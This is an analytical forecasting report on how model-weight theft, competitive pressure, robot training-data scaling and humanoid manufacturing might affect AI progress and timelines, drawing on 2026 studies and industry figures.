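A rival with more chips than the leader could overtake it. If the rival advanced at 120% of the leader's pace, it would close the remaining one-month gap in five months. In that case, the theft could bring forward the date when anyone first reaches a milestone, whereas in the other examples it changes only how far behind the rival is.

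### What weight security would protect

If copying by other routes keeps Chinese companies about four months behind, protecting the weights would stop a theft from cutting that lead to one month, but it would not make the lead longer than four. By the arithmetic above, protection would save the leader three months at first, and less as time passes.

If security slows the leader by 10% over two years, the leader loses 2.4 months, which is most of what a theft would have taken from it. This comparison slightly understates the value of security, because a rival that depends on copying the leader would slow down too. But it suggests that very strict security would be hard to justify just to protect the lead if stolen models never became more useful than they are today. Preventing misuse is a separate reason for security, since a thief could misuse a model without catching up.

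The case for security is much stronger for models that can do AI research, particularly if the company doesn't release them. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't access, and they may learn little about it from published research. Stealing the weights then becomes the quickest way to catch up. *AI 2027* describes a theft of this kind. A company that kept such a model private and well protected could extend its lead beyond four months, provided its secrets didn't leak either.

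### Would a narrower lead make the leader hurry?

A leader with a rival close behind has more reason to cut testing short, release early and spend more on chips. Business Today noted that US policymakers had counted on the gap with China as a strategic buffer. Losing that gap could also lead the government to remove obstacles to faster development.

However, the leading US companies already have close rivals at home. Between 13 November and 11 December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four models that scored between 150 and 154 on Epoch AI's index. A company whose nearest competitor is a few weeks behind is probably hurrying already. Cutting China's lag from four months to one would add to the pressure but might not add much speed, because chips and electricity also limit how fast a company can go.

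A company can be cautious even when its lead is narrow. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, when the best open-weight models were about four months behind. A company in the same position would probably be less willing to pause for six months, since a rival could pass it in that time.

If a theft affected timelines, it would probably do so more by making the leading company less cautious than by making it work harder. Working 5% faster for two years would bring a milestone forward by 1.2 months, while canceling a planned three-month pause for safety testing would bring it forward by three months.

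## How much does more data improve robots?

Better robots are the other possible accelerant. They depend partly on training data, which companies can collect. In experiments published in 2026, robots trained on more data succeeded at more tasks, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest amounts tested. More data seems to help much less with highly precise work.

### Why robots have no equivalent of the internet

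Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that people have to record robot demonstrations one by one, whereas the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens of existing text. Ordinary videos of people at work can't replace these demonstrations on their own, because they don't show which commands would make a robot do the same work.

The public supply of robot data is small. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) pooled 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, which gave 6,692 hours with recorded actions, including some from simulation. One person working full time would need a little over three years to record that much. The pool contains 2.9 million episodes, but they average about eight seconds each. The robots also use 26 formats for their actions, which makes it harder to train one policy on all of them.

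### Four sources of data

Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because it records commands that the robot carried out. Prices are hard to find, but assuming an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, 30,000 hours would cost $1.5 million and a million hours would cost $50 million. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, wrote that collecting data on that scale would take a fleet of robots decades. The time depends on the size of the fleet, since 500 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would record a million hours in one year.

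Operators move slowly and carefully when they control a robot hand with many joints, and a policy trained on their demonstrations copies their pace. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) reduced this problem by also training on sped-up versions of the demonstrations. At its fastest setting, the robot tidied a table in half the usual time and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. A policy trained only at normal speed, then sped up by skipping some of its actions, succeeded in 10 of 20.

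Another source is *egocentric video*, which people film with a head-mounted camera as they work. It needs no robot, so it can cover shops, kitchens and repair workshops at much lower cost. In November 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of it, with head and hand tracking, from a collection of one million hours. O'Shei notes that the video doesn't capture joint forces, touch or the limits of any particular robot's wrist or gripper.

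Researchers partly fill the gap by estimating the position of each finger and converting it into joint angles for a robot hand. In Ma and colleagues' results, this conversion helped more than the video itself. Their robot succeeded in 50% of attempts without human video and 52.5% with video alone. Adding wrist movements raised the success rate to 56.3%, and adding finger movements raised it to 65%. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also found that policies trained on wrist movements alone performed poorly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early.

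Simulated demonstrations cost even less, because a script that knows the exact position of every object can produce thousands without an operator. But simulators reproduce friction, soft materials and contact imperfectly, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Simulated recordings made up only about 1% of the hours that Ma and colleagues used for initial training.

Robots in commercial use can record data while they work. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that robots from the US company Dyna Robotics were running 16 hours a day in hotels, restaurants, laundromats and gyms. At that rate, about 170 robots would record a million hours of data in a year. However, they would mostly repeat a few tasks, and a company can only collect data this way once its robots are good enough for paid work.

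Even failed attempts are useful for some kinds of training. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes a policy with two main parts. One predicts images of what should happen next, and the other infers which movements would lead there. The second part can learn from a dropped cup as well as from a successful pour, because it only has to connect movements with their results. Developers often combine several sources of data. *LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu et al., 2026), for example, uses more than 30,000 hours of mixed data.

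### What happened when developers added data

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links performance to the amount of data, computing power or model size. To find one for data, researchers train versions of a policy on different amounts of data and give them all the same tests. At least five teams did this in 2026. *GE-Act 2.0*, *EgoScale* and *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* report such tests, as does *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), for a model called E2EWAM. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced Dyna-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of human video, and topicqueue gives its results in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

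| Experiment | Data varied | What stayed the same | Tests for each amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0*, September | 300 to 30,000 hours, mostly from robots | Pretrained parts and training method | 100 short tasks, ten attempts each, on each of two robots | Success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% on the main robot |
| Zhao and colleagues, November | 200 to 3,000 hours from robots | Model, number of training steps | Five tasks under unfamiliar conditions | Success rose from 8% to 37.3% |
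| Zheng and colleagues, February | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Robot demonstrations of each task | Five tasks, about 20 attempts each | Average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues, December | 0 to 7,831 hours of human video | Robot and simulated data, model, number of training steps | Four tasks, 20 attempts each | Success rose from 50% to 65% |
| Dyna-2, August (topicqueue) | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | Model | 14 tasks | Success rose from 20% to 53% |

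The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. *GE-Act 2.0* had the broadest test. Its tasks were short actions such as picking up, pouring, stacking and folding, but the rooms, lighting and individual objects were new to the robots, and the team gave them no practice on the tasks. The other experiments had fewer and mostly harder tasks, and the robots first trained on demonstrations of them. In *EgoScale*, for example, a robot with 22 joints in each hand had to draw liquid into a syringe, inject it into another tube and throw the syringe away. The *EgoScale* score included partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot completed 71% of its attempts.

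The weakest version in the *GE-Act 2.0* experiment had learned from much more than the 300 hours of data, because all versions started from parts that the team had already trained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot recordings. The versions with more data also trained for longer, up to a limit, so some of the improvement came from extra computation.

Zhao and colleagues kept the computing power fixed, which makes their experiment the cleanest test of data from robots. The model with 200 hours of data was trained on each recording about 15 times, while the model with 3,000 hours was trained on each about once. The tasks included folding clothes, moving a USB plug from one port to another and placing a ring on a post on a rotating platform. The success rate rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours, by about 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data.

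Human video produced a similar pattern in *EgoScale* and also reduced the need for robot data. After further training on 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings, the policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Ma and colleagues found that their policy did better with a quarter of the robot demonstrations than π0.5, a well-known competing model, did with all of them. Their policy gained 15 points from human video, but they tested each version 80 times, and chance alone could produce a gap nearly that large. The steady rise at every step makes a real effect more likely.

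Dyna-2 extends the range to a million hours, although these are a company's own results on tasks it chose. The average rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and then 53% with each tenfold increase in data. But on one task, turning the key of a lockbox, the robot never succeeded with up to 100,000 hours of video, then succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Similarly, in *GE-Act 2.0*, the main robot failed every attempt to straighten objects when trained on up to 5,000 hours of data, but succeeded 30% of the time with 30,000. A smooth average can therefore hide sudden jumps in individual skills, which makes it harder to predict when robots will learn a particular job.

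### Robots need practice at each skill

The mix of data matters as well as the amount. Wiping and sweeping are similar movements, but the training data in *GE-Act 2.0* contained 824 hours of wiping and only 65 of sweeping. The main robot succeeded at 76.7% of its wiping attempts and 3.3% of its sweeping attempts. It also had trouble with instructions such as "second from the left", which made up about one in 770 of the training instructions.

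Across 19 groups of skills, the odds of success were about seven times as high for each tenfold increase in hours of practice. This probably overstates the effect of practice alone, because developers may collect the most data on skills that are easier to demonstrate. Making the whole dataset ten times larger only about doubled the odds, though the shared pretrained parts may have hidden some of the benefit.

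Some learning transfers between robots. The second robot in *GE-Act 2.0* supplied less than 2% of the data in the final training stage, yet its success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1%. It succeeded in 20% of attempts to flip objects, with only 1.2 hours of its own practice at that skill. Companies that change their hardware therefore don't have to start collecting data from scratch.

### Precision can require enormous amounts of data

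Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied how much more data a robot needs as a task becomes more exact. A simulated robot arm learned from demonstrations to put a square peg into a square hole. The researchers varied the *clearance*, the gap between the peg and the hole, from 10 mm down to 4 mm. At each clearance, the failure rate fell with the number of demonstrations *N* according to a power law:

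failure rate ∝ *N*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* measures how much the robot benefits from more data. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many demonstrations. At 10 mm, *a* is 0.72, so the robot needs about 2.6 times as many. At 4 mm, *a* is 0.19, so it needs about 38 times as many.

| Clearance | Exponent *a* | Data needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much |
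| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

Larger improvements require much more data. Cutting failures from 10% to 1% would take about 24 times the data at 10 mm and about 180,000 times at 4 mm. Of the three tasks, peg insertion also needed the smallest increase in data to reduce failures. For stacking slender blocks, halving the failure rate took about 14 times the data even with the widest blocks.

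A second formula gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

Here *P* is the clearance, *m* and *n* are fitted constants, and *c* is the limit that more data can't get the robot past. As *P* approaches *c*, the fraction grows without bound, so the data needed rises faster than exponentially. The limit for peg insertion was 2.35 mm. If the logarithms are to base 2, which makes the constants in the two formulas agree, 90% success takes about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm, 300,000 at 5 mm and 29 million at 4 mm.

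This limit depends on the whole system. It rose to 3.85 mm when Xu and colleagues removed the robot's wrist camera, and fell to 1.27 mm when they used cleaner demonstrations. The original demonstrations paused at the hole to correct the peg's position, so the training data paired similar images with different movements. The new ones went straight in. About half of these attempts failed, but the researchers kept only the successes. If the other constants stayed the same, switching to the new demonstrations would cut the number needed for 90% success at 4 mm from 29 million to about 250,000.

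The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiment took place entirely in simulation, with one training run for each combination of clearance and data. Many of the values used to fit the second formula are extrapolations from the first, so its close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The policies learned only by imitation, and learning by trial and error might scale differently. Industrial arms with pre-programmed movements already do much finer work, so 2.35 mm is not a limit on what machines can do.

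### Breadth and reliability

The two findings are compatible. More data gives a robot experience of more objects, rooms and skills, so its average success across many different tasks rises steadily. Xu and colleagues instead kept the task the same and made it stricter. A robot that can't see the last few millimetres, or can't feel whether a peg has caught on the edge, gains little from another thousand examples.

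The broad experiments show signs of the same divide. In a smaller test within *GE-Act 2.0*, the robot had to pick out one of four objects. It touched only the right one in 95% of attempts but picked it up in just 37.5%. The main robot's gripper also tended to drop large cups while shaking them. The other robot was better at shaking and stirring with far less data, apparently because its gripper was wider.

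When a robot fails at a task, it isn't always clear whether the cause is its training data or its hardware. Neither robot in *GE-Act 2.0* opened or closed a zip in any of 240 attempts. The hardware may have been inadequate, since zips require a precise pinch and a steady pull, but the dataset also contained only 16 hours of practice with them. Researchers could test this by having a person operate the same robot. If the person succeeds easily, the hands and cameras are good enough and the policy needs better training.

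Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. If a job has ten steps and a robot completes each one 90% of the time, it finishes the job in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in about 90%. An investment note summarised in CFi.CN's *Dyna-2验证百万小时定律 具身智能机器人加速落地* (2026) predicts that robots will spread first in narrow uses, which require less ability to handle unfamiliar situations. This is plausible for jobs such as folding towels, where the robot can try again. It is less convincing for precision assembly, which is also a narrow use, because a failed attempt may damage the part.

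Collecting more data is the most promising way to expand the range of tasks robots can do. Tasks that require precision may depend more on better sensors, cleaner demonstrations and more capable hands. Manufacturers would have to produce those hands cheaply and in large numbers.

### What ten times more data might bring

In *GE-Act 2.0*, the main robot's success rate rose 27 percentage points as its data grew a hundredfold, or an average of 13.5 points for each tenfold increase. If this continued, 300,000 hours of data would raise its success rate from 44% to about 58%, and the second robot's to about 40%. But the main robot gained about eight points per tenfold increase up to 5,000 hours and about 22 after that, so its success rate at 300,000 hours could be anywhere from 52% to 66%.

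The line can't stay straight forever, since no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time. In *EgoScale*, a straight line through the first and last scores would reach a perfect 1.0 at about 170,000 hours. The formula that Zheng and colleagues fitted to their policy's prediction errors has the same problem:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

*D* is defined as the number of hours, but 20,000 hours would then give an error below zero, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error would reach zero at about three million hours, which can't happen because people do the same task in different ways and no policy could predict every movement. Dyna-2 has already used a million hours, and Dyna Robotics is aiming for ten million, so the company may soon find out where the gains start to shrink.

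Ten times more data would also have to include ten times more of the rare skills. Another 270,000 hours of picking up cups would do little to teach a robot to use zips. And developers would need more computing power to make good use of the extra data. In an experiment by Zholus and colleagues, data was the limit instead. They trained larger models for longer on the same data, and the models' prediction errors approached a floor that more computing power could not lower. But training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor, so a better method can also improve on the trend.

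The next tenfold increase in data is easily achievable. About 150 people operating robots full time could record 300,000 hours in a year, for $15 million at the assumed price. If the straight-line trend continues, reaching 90% on the same 100 tasks by adding data alone would take about 75 million hours, or $3.75 billion and 37,500 operators for a year. The largest AI companies could afford this, but few customers need one robot that does all 100 tasks without practice. Training for a particular job is much cheaper. The policy that Ma and colleagues trained on demonstrations of table tidying succeeded in all 20 of its attempts at normal speed.

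## How quickly could capable robots be built in large numbers?

Training data is only useful if there are robots to use it. Manufacturers will probably ship more than 50,000 *humanoids*, robots with a roughly human shape, in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. Most of them, however, perform at events, guide visitors or take part in research. So far, the robots' limited abilities have held back their use in industry more than a lack of factories to build them. If engineers solve the remaining problems with hands and durability, precision parts will probably run short next.

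### Shipments and prices

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Another quarter at that rate would bring the year's total to about 54,000.

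Other counts of first-half shipments differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a research firm's count of 19,100 worldwide and an industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The head of another Chinese industry group put China's shipments above 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

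Some counts include robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, which probably explains more of the disagreement than differences over what counts as shipped. The Chinese company Unitree excludes these robots from the roughly 18,000 humanoids it had built by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The definition of shipped may still explain part of the disagreement. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids and shipped 5,511, but booked sales of only 5,215 because some customers hadn't yet accepted theirs. These figures differ by less than 10%.

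Unitree and another Chinese company, AgiBot, lead the market. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, according to Counterpoint figures in 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. US companies are far behind, with Figure and Tesla each shipping a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AgiBot's first-half revenue was close to $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Dividing that by its shipments gives a rough estimate of its average price.

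| Robot | Price | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, the size of a child | About $13,500 | Selling price | Binder |
| Tesla Optimus, full size | $20,000 | Reported target | Binder |
| AgiBot, all models | Up to about $31,000 | Company revenue per humanoid shipped | Global Times |
| UBTECH, full size | About $114,000 | 2025 revenue per unit, including services | 廖 |
| Industrial arm | $20,000 to $150,000 | Typical range | VerWey |

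The cheapest humanoids are too small for most factory work. UBTECH, which sells mainly to manufacturers, received more than eight times the price of a G1 for each full-size robot. Unitree's low prices seem to cover its costs, since it made a profit of 112 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026. That was 28% less than a year earlier, even though revenue had risen by 70%, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026).

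Industrial arms are a much larger and older business. VerWey reports that China alone installs nearly 290,000 industrial robots a year, more than Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany combined. ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA make about three quarters of the world's supply. Worldwide installations fell between 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers already know how to make good arms in large numbers, but engineers have to program each arm and arrange the workplace around it, which makes many jobs too expensive to automate.

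### How many robots do paid work?

Counterpoint Research found that performances, research and data production accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Guiding visitors and helping shoppers made up another 19%, according to 杨. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Many robots in data production are controlled by a person to record demonstrations. A robot that dances at a theme park earns money but may only be repeating a fixed routine.

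Some of the 4,000 do production work. AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and the battery maker CATL has accepted Galbot's S1, a two-armed robot on wheels, on one of its lines. Others are on trial, including UBTECH's Walker S robots, which have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts. So probably a few thousand humanoids at most do paid industrial work without an operator. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027, which would require their share to quadruple within a year or so.

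Manufacturers publish far more about shipments than about how well the robots work. One exception is Figure, which reported in late 2025 that its robots at a BMW plant had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 parts an hour. That is a useful rate for one simple job, but the figures are the company's own, and 1,250 hours is only about eight months of full-time work for one person. VerWey notes that humanoids rarely outperform people in warehouses.

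UBTECH's results suggest that factory capacity wasn't the main constraint in early 2026. By the end of 2025, the company could build more than 6,000 robots a year, or 3,000 every six months, but it delivered only about 1,000 in the first half of 2026. It has raised its target for the Walker S to 5,000 for the year, so sales may soon catch up with capacity.

### What the hardware still lacks

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on an October earnings call that the Optimus robot's hands, durability and AI all needed work before Tesla could deliver it to outside customers. He now expects those deliveries around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

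Hands are the hardest part to design. Fingers need to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough to withstand constant wear, and unlike human skin, they can't heal. More factory space wouldn't fix this, because nobody yet has a design that does both well for years. Simple grippers last longer and cost less, but a robot with a gripper can do fewer jobs unless someone adapts the parts and tools to suit it.

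Touch sensors are poor in quality, and too few factories make them. VerWey describes an acute shortage of good ones and cites financial analysts who list them among the few humanoid components that suppliers can't yet mass-produce. The other two are six-axis torque sensors, which measure force and twist in every direction, and *planetary roller screws*, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong, straight push. Torque sensors and roller screws already work, so the difficulty is making them cheaply in large numbers.

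Ordinary motors have become more powerful and cheaper. A humanoid needs 20 to 30 or more *actuators*, the units of motor and gears that move its joints, so small savings on each one add up. Tesla uses custom gears that its engineers still consider a reliability risk. For most actuators, though, the obstacles are cost and production volume.

Batteries mainly affect a robot's cost and convenience. A typical humanoid has a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. If it uses 500 watts on average, a 3 kilowatt-hour battery lasts six hours, after which someone has to charge it or swap in a spare. An arm bolted to a factory floor can run on mains power.

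Durability may take the longest to improve. Musk said Tesla had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of workers who cost $30 an hour. At that rate, a robot that broke down permanently after 30 days would save only $21,600. Even at UBTECH's average price, a robot that met Binder's assumptions would pay for itself in about five months, so price alone doesn't explain why manufacturers buy so few.

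Testing a joint's durability over 10,000 hours of continuous running takes almost 14 months, and if a gear fails near the end, engineers have to change it and test again. They can speed this up by testing many robots at once and putting them under extra strain, but this doesn't reveal every fault that appears with age. VerWey adds that it is slow and expensive to find out whether a part failed because of fatigue, its surroundings or a poor fit, and that the industry has hardly any repair businesses yet.

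Robots also have to be safe around people. Factories usually put fast industrial arms behind fences and fit them with a button that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, a problem that is still only partly solved. A wheeled robot can stop safely, so the remaining obstacles are mostly the cost of sensors and the need to work slowly near people.

### Is hardware the bottleneck?

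Binder says hardware isn't the bottleneck, because people have done skilled work with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. VerWey argues that key parts are still immature, that the supply chain has few standard parts, and that dexterous hands are hard to make. The two claims apply to different kinds of work.

Binder's argument works best for digging, lifting, welding, moving goods and loading machines. Excavators, cranes and industrial arms already have enough strength and precision for these jobs. Companies can also redesign a job around the machine, for instance by attaching a tool directly to an arm so the robot doesn't need fingers. Binder expects such machines to make up most of the workforce in an automated economy, with few humanoids.

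VerWey's argument fits work that depends on touch, such as threading, inserting connectors or handling stretchy cloth. Industrial robots that work well with boxes and car parts fail badly with textiles. Aircraft and weapons factories are particularly hard to automate because they make many different products in small numbers and often change their tools, so their robots need to be versatile as well as precise.

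Binder is probably right that existing designs could do much more with better control, especially in workplaces built for them, although remote operation doesn't show that machines can compete with workers on cost. But Tesla's problems show that a general-purpose humanoid still needs better hardware, even with a good controller.

Neither argument settles how many robots companies could make. Binder accepts that the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply. In February 2026, VerWey put humanoid shipments in the hundreds, but Fortune's figures show that companies shipped more than 13,000 in 2025. Suppliers have evidently provided parts for tens of thousands of humanoids, many of them small, which suggests that the supply chain can grow faster than VerWey expected.

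### From fifty thousand to ten million a year

Suppose that companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026. To make ten million a year, they would have to increase output 200-fold.

| Year | Output if it doubles every year | Output if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| 2029 | 400,000 | 1.35 million |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 4.05 million |
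| 2031 | 1.6 million | 12.15 million |
| 2032 | 3.2 million | |
| 2033 | 6.4 million | |
| 2034 | 12.8 million | |

Annual robot output would pass ten million in 2034 if it doubled every year and in 2031 if it tripled. The growth rate matters more than the disagreement about current shipments. If output started from 80,000, roughly twice the highest half-year count, it would reach ten million in 2033 by doubling every year, and the date for tripling would still be 2031.

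Electric cars grew more slowly than either path. Carmakers sold about 120,000 worldwide in 2012, including plug-in hybrids, and more than ten million in 2022. Sales grew about 56% a year on average, although they roughly doubled in 2021. At that average rate, humanoids would reach ten million in 2038, after 12 years. But a humanoid needs much less material than a car. At 70 kilograms each, ten million robots would weigh about as much as half a million cars, so manufacturers wouldn't need factories on the scale of the car industry's.

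Wartime production shows how fast output can grow when a government puts industry to work on one goal. The United States stopped making civilian cars in early 1942, and carmakers turned to aircraft, tanks and engines. US output of military aircraft rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to 96,000 in 1944. It more than doubled in the first year, but growth over the whole period averaged about 70% a year. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and needed until 1944 to produce about one bomber an hour. The manufacturers had a guaranteed buyer and aircraft that already worked.

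Tesla is attempting something similar without a finished design. It has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, that could make a million robots a year. Musk said reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). By December, he was talking about large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). If Tesla ran the line at full capacity in 2028, it alone would make more than twice the world total on the tripling path. But it has already delayed deliveries to customers, and it can't sell a million robots unless they are useful. It also plans to keep the first 10,000 to 20,000 to practise tasks and collect data. Unitree plans to spend two years building a smaller plant that could make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000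 four-legged robots a year.

Market forecasts imply slower growth. IDC (2026), a research firm, expects shipments to grow about 79% a year, from 50,000 robots to more than 510,000 in 2030. The bank Morgan Stanley expects sales of 446,000 in China that year, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). These forecasts may be too low, since Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 estimate for China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026).

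Output could plausibly triple again in 2027, because companies have already invested in production lines. To keep tripling, they would need far more industrial customers, which depends on robots having better hands and greater durability. If those improvements come soon, production of 400,000 to 1.35 million humanoids a year seems achievable by 2029, and it would most likely reach ten million a year in the mid-2030s. A wartime effort might bring that forward to the early 2030s. If the robots remain useful mainly for shows and research, demand will run out long before then.

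### Parts that could run short

Making 50,000 humanoids a year would take 1 to 1.5 million actuators, and making ten million would take 200 to 300 million. Ten million humanoids would also need 100 million touch sensors if every fingertip had one. Precision gears, roller screws, torque sensors and touch sensors are therefore the parts most likely to run short. Suppliers will hesitate to build factories for them while each robot company uses different parts and changes its designs. VerWey warns that many suppliers mainly serve the car and aerospace industries and would put those customers first.

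Batteries are unlikely to run short. Building ten million robots a year would take 20 to 40 gigawatt-hours of batteries, about as much as 330,000 to 670,000 electric cars with 60 kilowatt-hour batteries. Rare-earth magnets, which make electric motors small and powerful, are a greater risk because China makes most of them and restricted exports of some in April 2025.

China also dominates production of complete humanoids. The research firm IDC estimated its share of global shipments in the first half of 2026 at 77.9%, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), and estimates go as high as 97%. Zhang Feng, who heads a Chinese industry group, said Chinese companies now make everything from key chips to complete robots.

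China still relies on foreign parts. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% of the market for the type of precision gear it makes, and German companies are strong in grippers. Some reports put the foreign share of components in Chinese robots at 75%. VerWey thinks this is probably too high, because Chinese robot makers often buy from local suppliers that such reports miss, and companies such as Leaderdrive are winning customers from Japanese competitors.

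The United States would find it harder to build robots in large numbers alone. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla is building a factory in Texas that it eventually wants to produce ten million robots a year, but that it has also been looking at Chinese suppliers for mass production. A US company could design a better robot and still have to wait for parts from China, while Chinese makers could use the same suppliers to expand first. So if robots can do ordinary factory work within a few years, China is better placed to build them quickly, even if US companies lead in the AI that controls them.

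## Does progress in AI wait for robots?

Progress toward milestones that AI can reach entirely in software probably does not wait for robots. Robots could speed up AI research by helping to build chip factories, power plants and data centres. But those projects take years, and AI may be doing most AI research before robots can do much of the building. Robots matter far more for milestones that include physical work.

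### What robots could add

AI developers need chips, electricity, data centres, experiments, research ideas and training data. The table gives a rough judgement of what better robots would add to each, and how soon.

| Input | What is scarce | What better robots could add | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Packaging, memory and the factories for both | Little in existing factories, faster construction of new ones | Five years or more |
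| Electricity | Grid connections and power equipment | Faster construction of power plants and lines | Three to five years or more |
| Data centres | Skilled building workers | Extra labour on site | Two to four years |
| Experiments | Computing power | Only what extra chips make possible | Five years or more |
| Research ideas | Good judgement about what to try | Almost nothing | Not applicable |
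| Training data | Recordings of physical work | A lot for robots, little for software | Already |

Data centres' electricity use surged in 2025 despite "tightening bottlenecks", according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). The agency's latest *World Energy Outlook* lists grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

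Chip factories already move and process chips almost entirely by machine, so more capable robots would add little to the output of an existing factory. To produce more chips, companies have to build new factories and fill them with specialised equipment. Robots might shorten the construction, but making the equipment requires the kind of precision that robots have the most trouble learning.

Grid connections are slow partly because engineers have to study how each one would affect the network and authorities have to grant permits. Robots wouldn't shorten either step, though they could later help make transformers and put up power lines.

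Robots could help soonest on building sites. In the full calculations behind Binder's essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one robot running around the clock replaces about four workers. On that basis, the 50,000 or so humanoids that companies will make in 2026 could do the work of 200,000 people. That would noticeably speed up data centre construction if the robots could run cables, join pipes and work safely around people. They can't yet do this reliably, so their limited skills are a bigger constraint than their numbers.

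Suppose computing capacity doubles every year and robots cut six months from the time it takes to build a data centre. Developers would then have about 41% more computing power at any given date if there were enough chips to fill the buildings, but would gain nothing if chips were the scarcest input.

### Better methods still need chips

AI's recent gains have depended heavily on research ideas, which robots can't supply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of these advanced the state of the art.

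Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The reinforcement learning that followed can produce such differences. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in the first stage but scored 137 to o3's 149.

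These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of methods from that of chips, because reinforcement learning also takes computing power. Anthropic hasn't published how much each new method contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so a company can need an enormous number of chips to discover how to train an efficient model.

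Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how the two inputs combine:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling labour raises the pace by 46%, while doubling the computing power for research raises it by 37%. The 41% gain in computing power from faster construction would raise the pace by about 17%. If that lasted for a year before the milestone, it would save two months. This is a generous estimate of the robots' effect, since it assumes they take six months off every construction project and that chips are plentiful.

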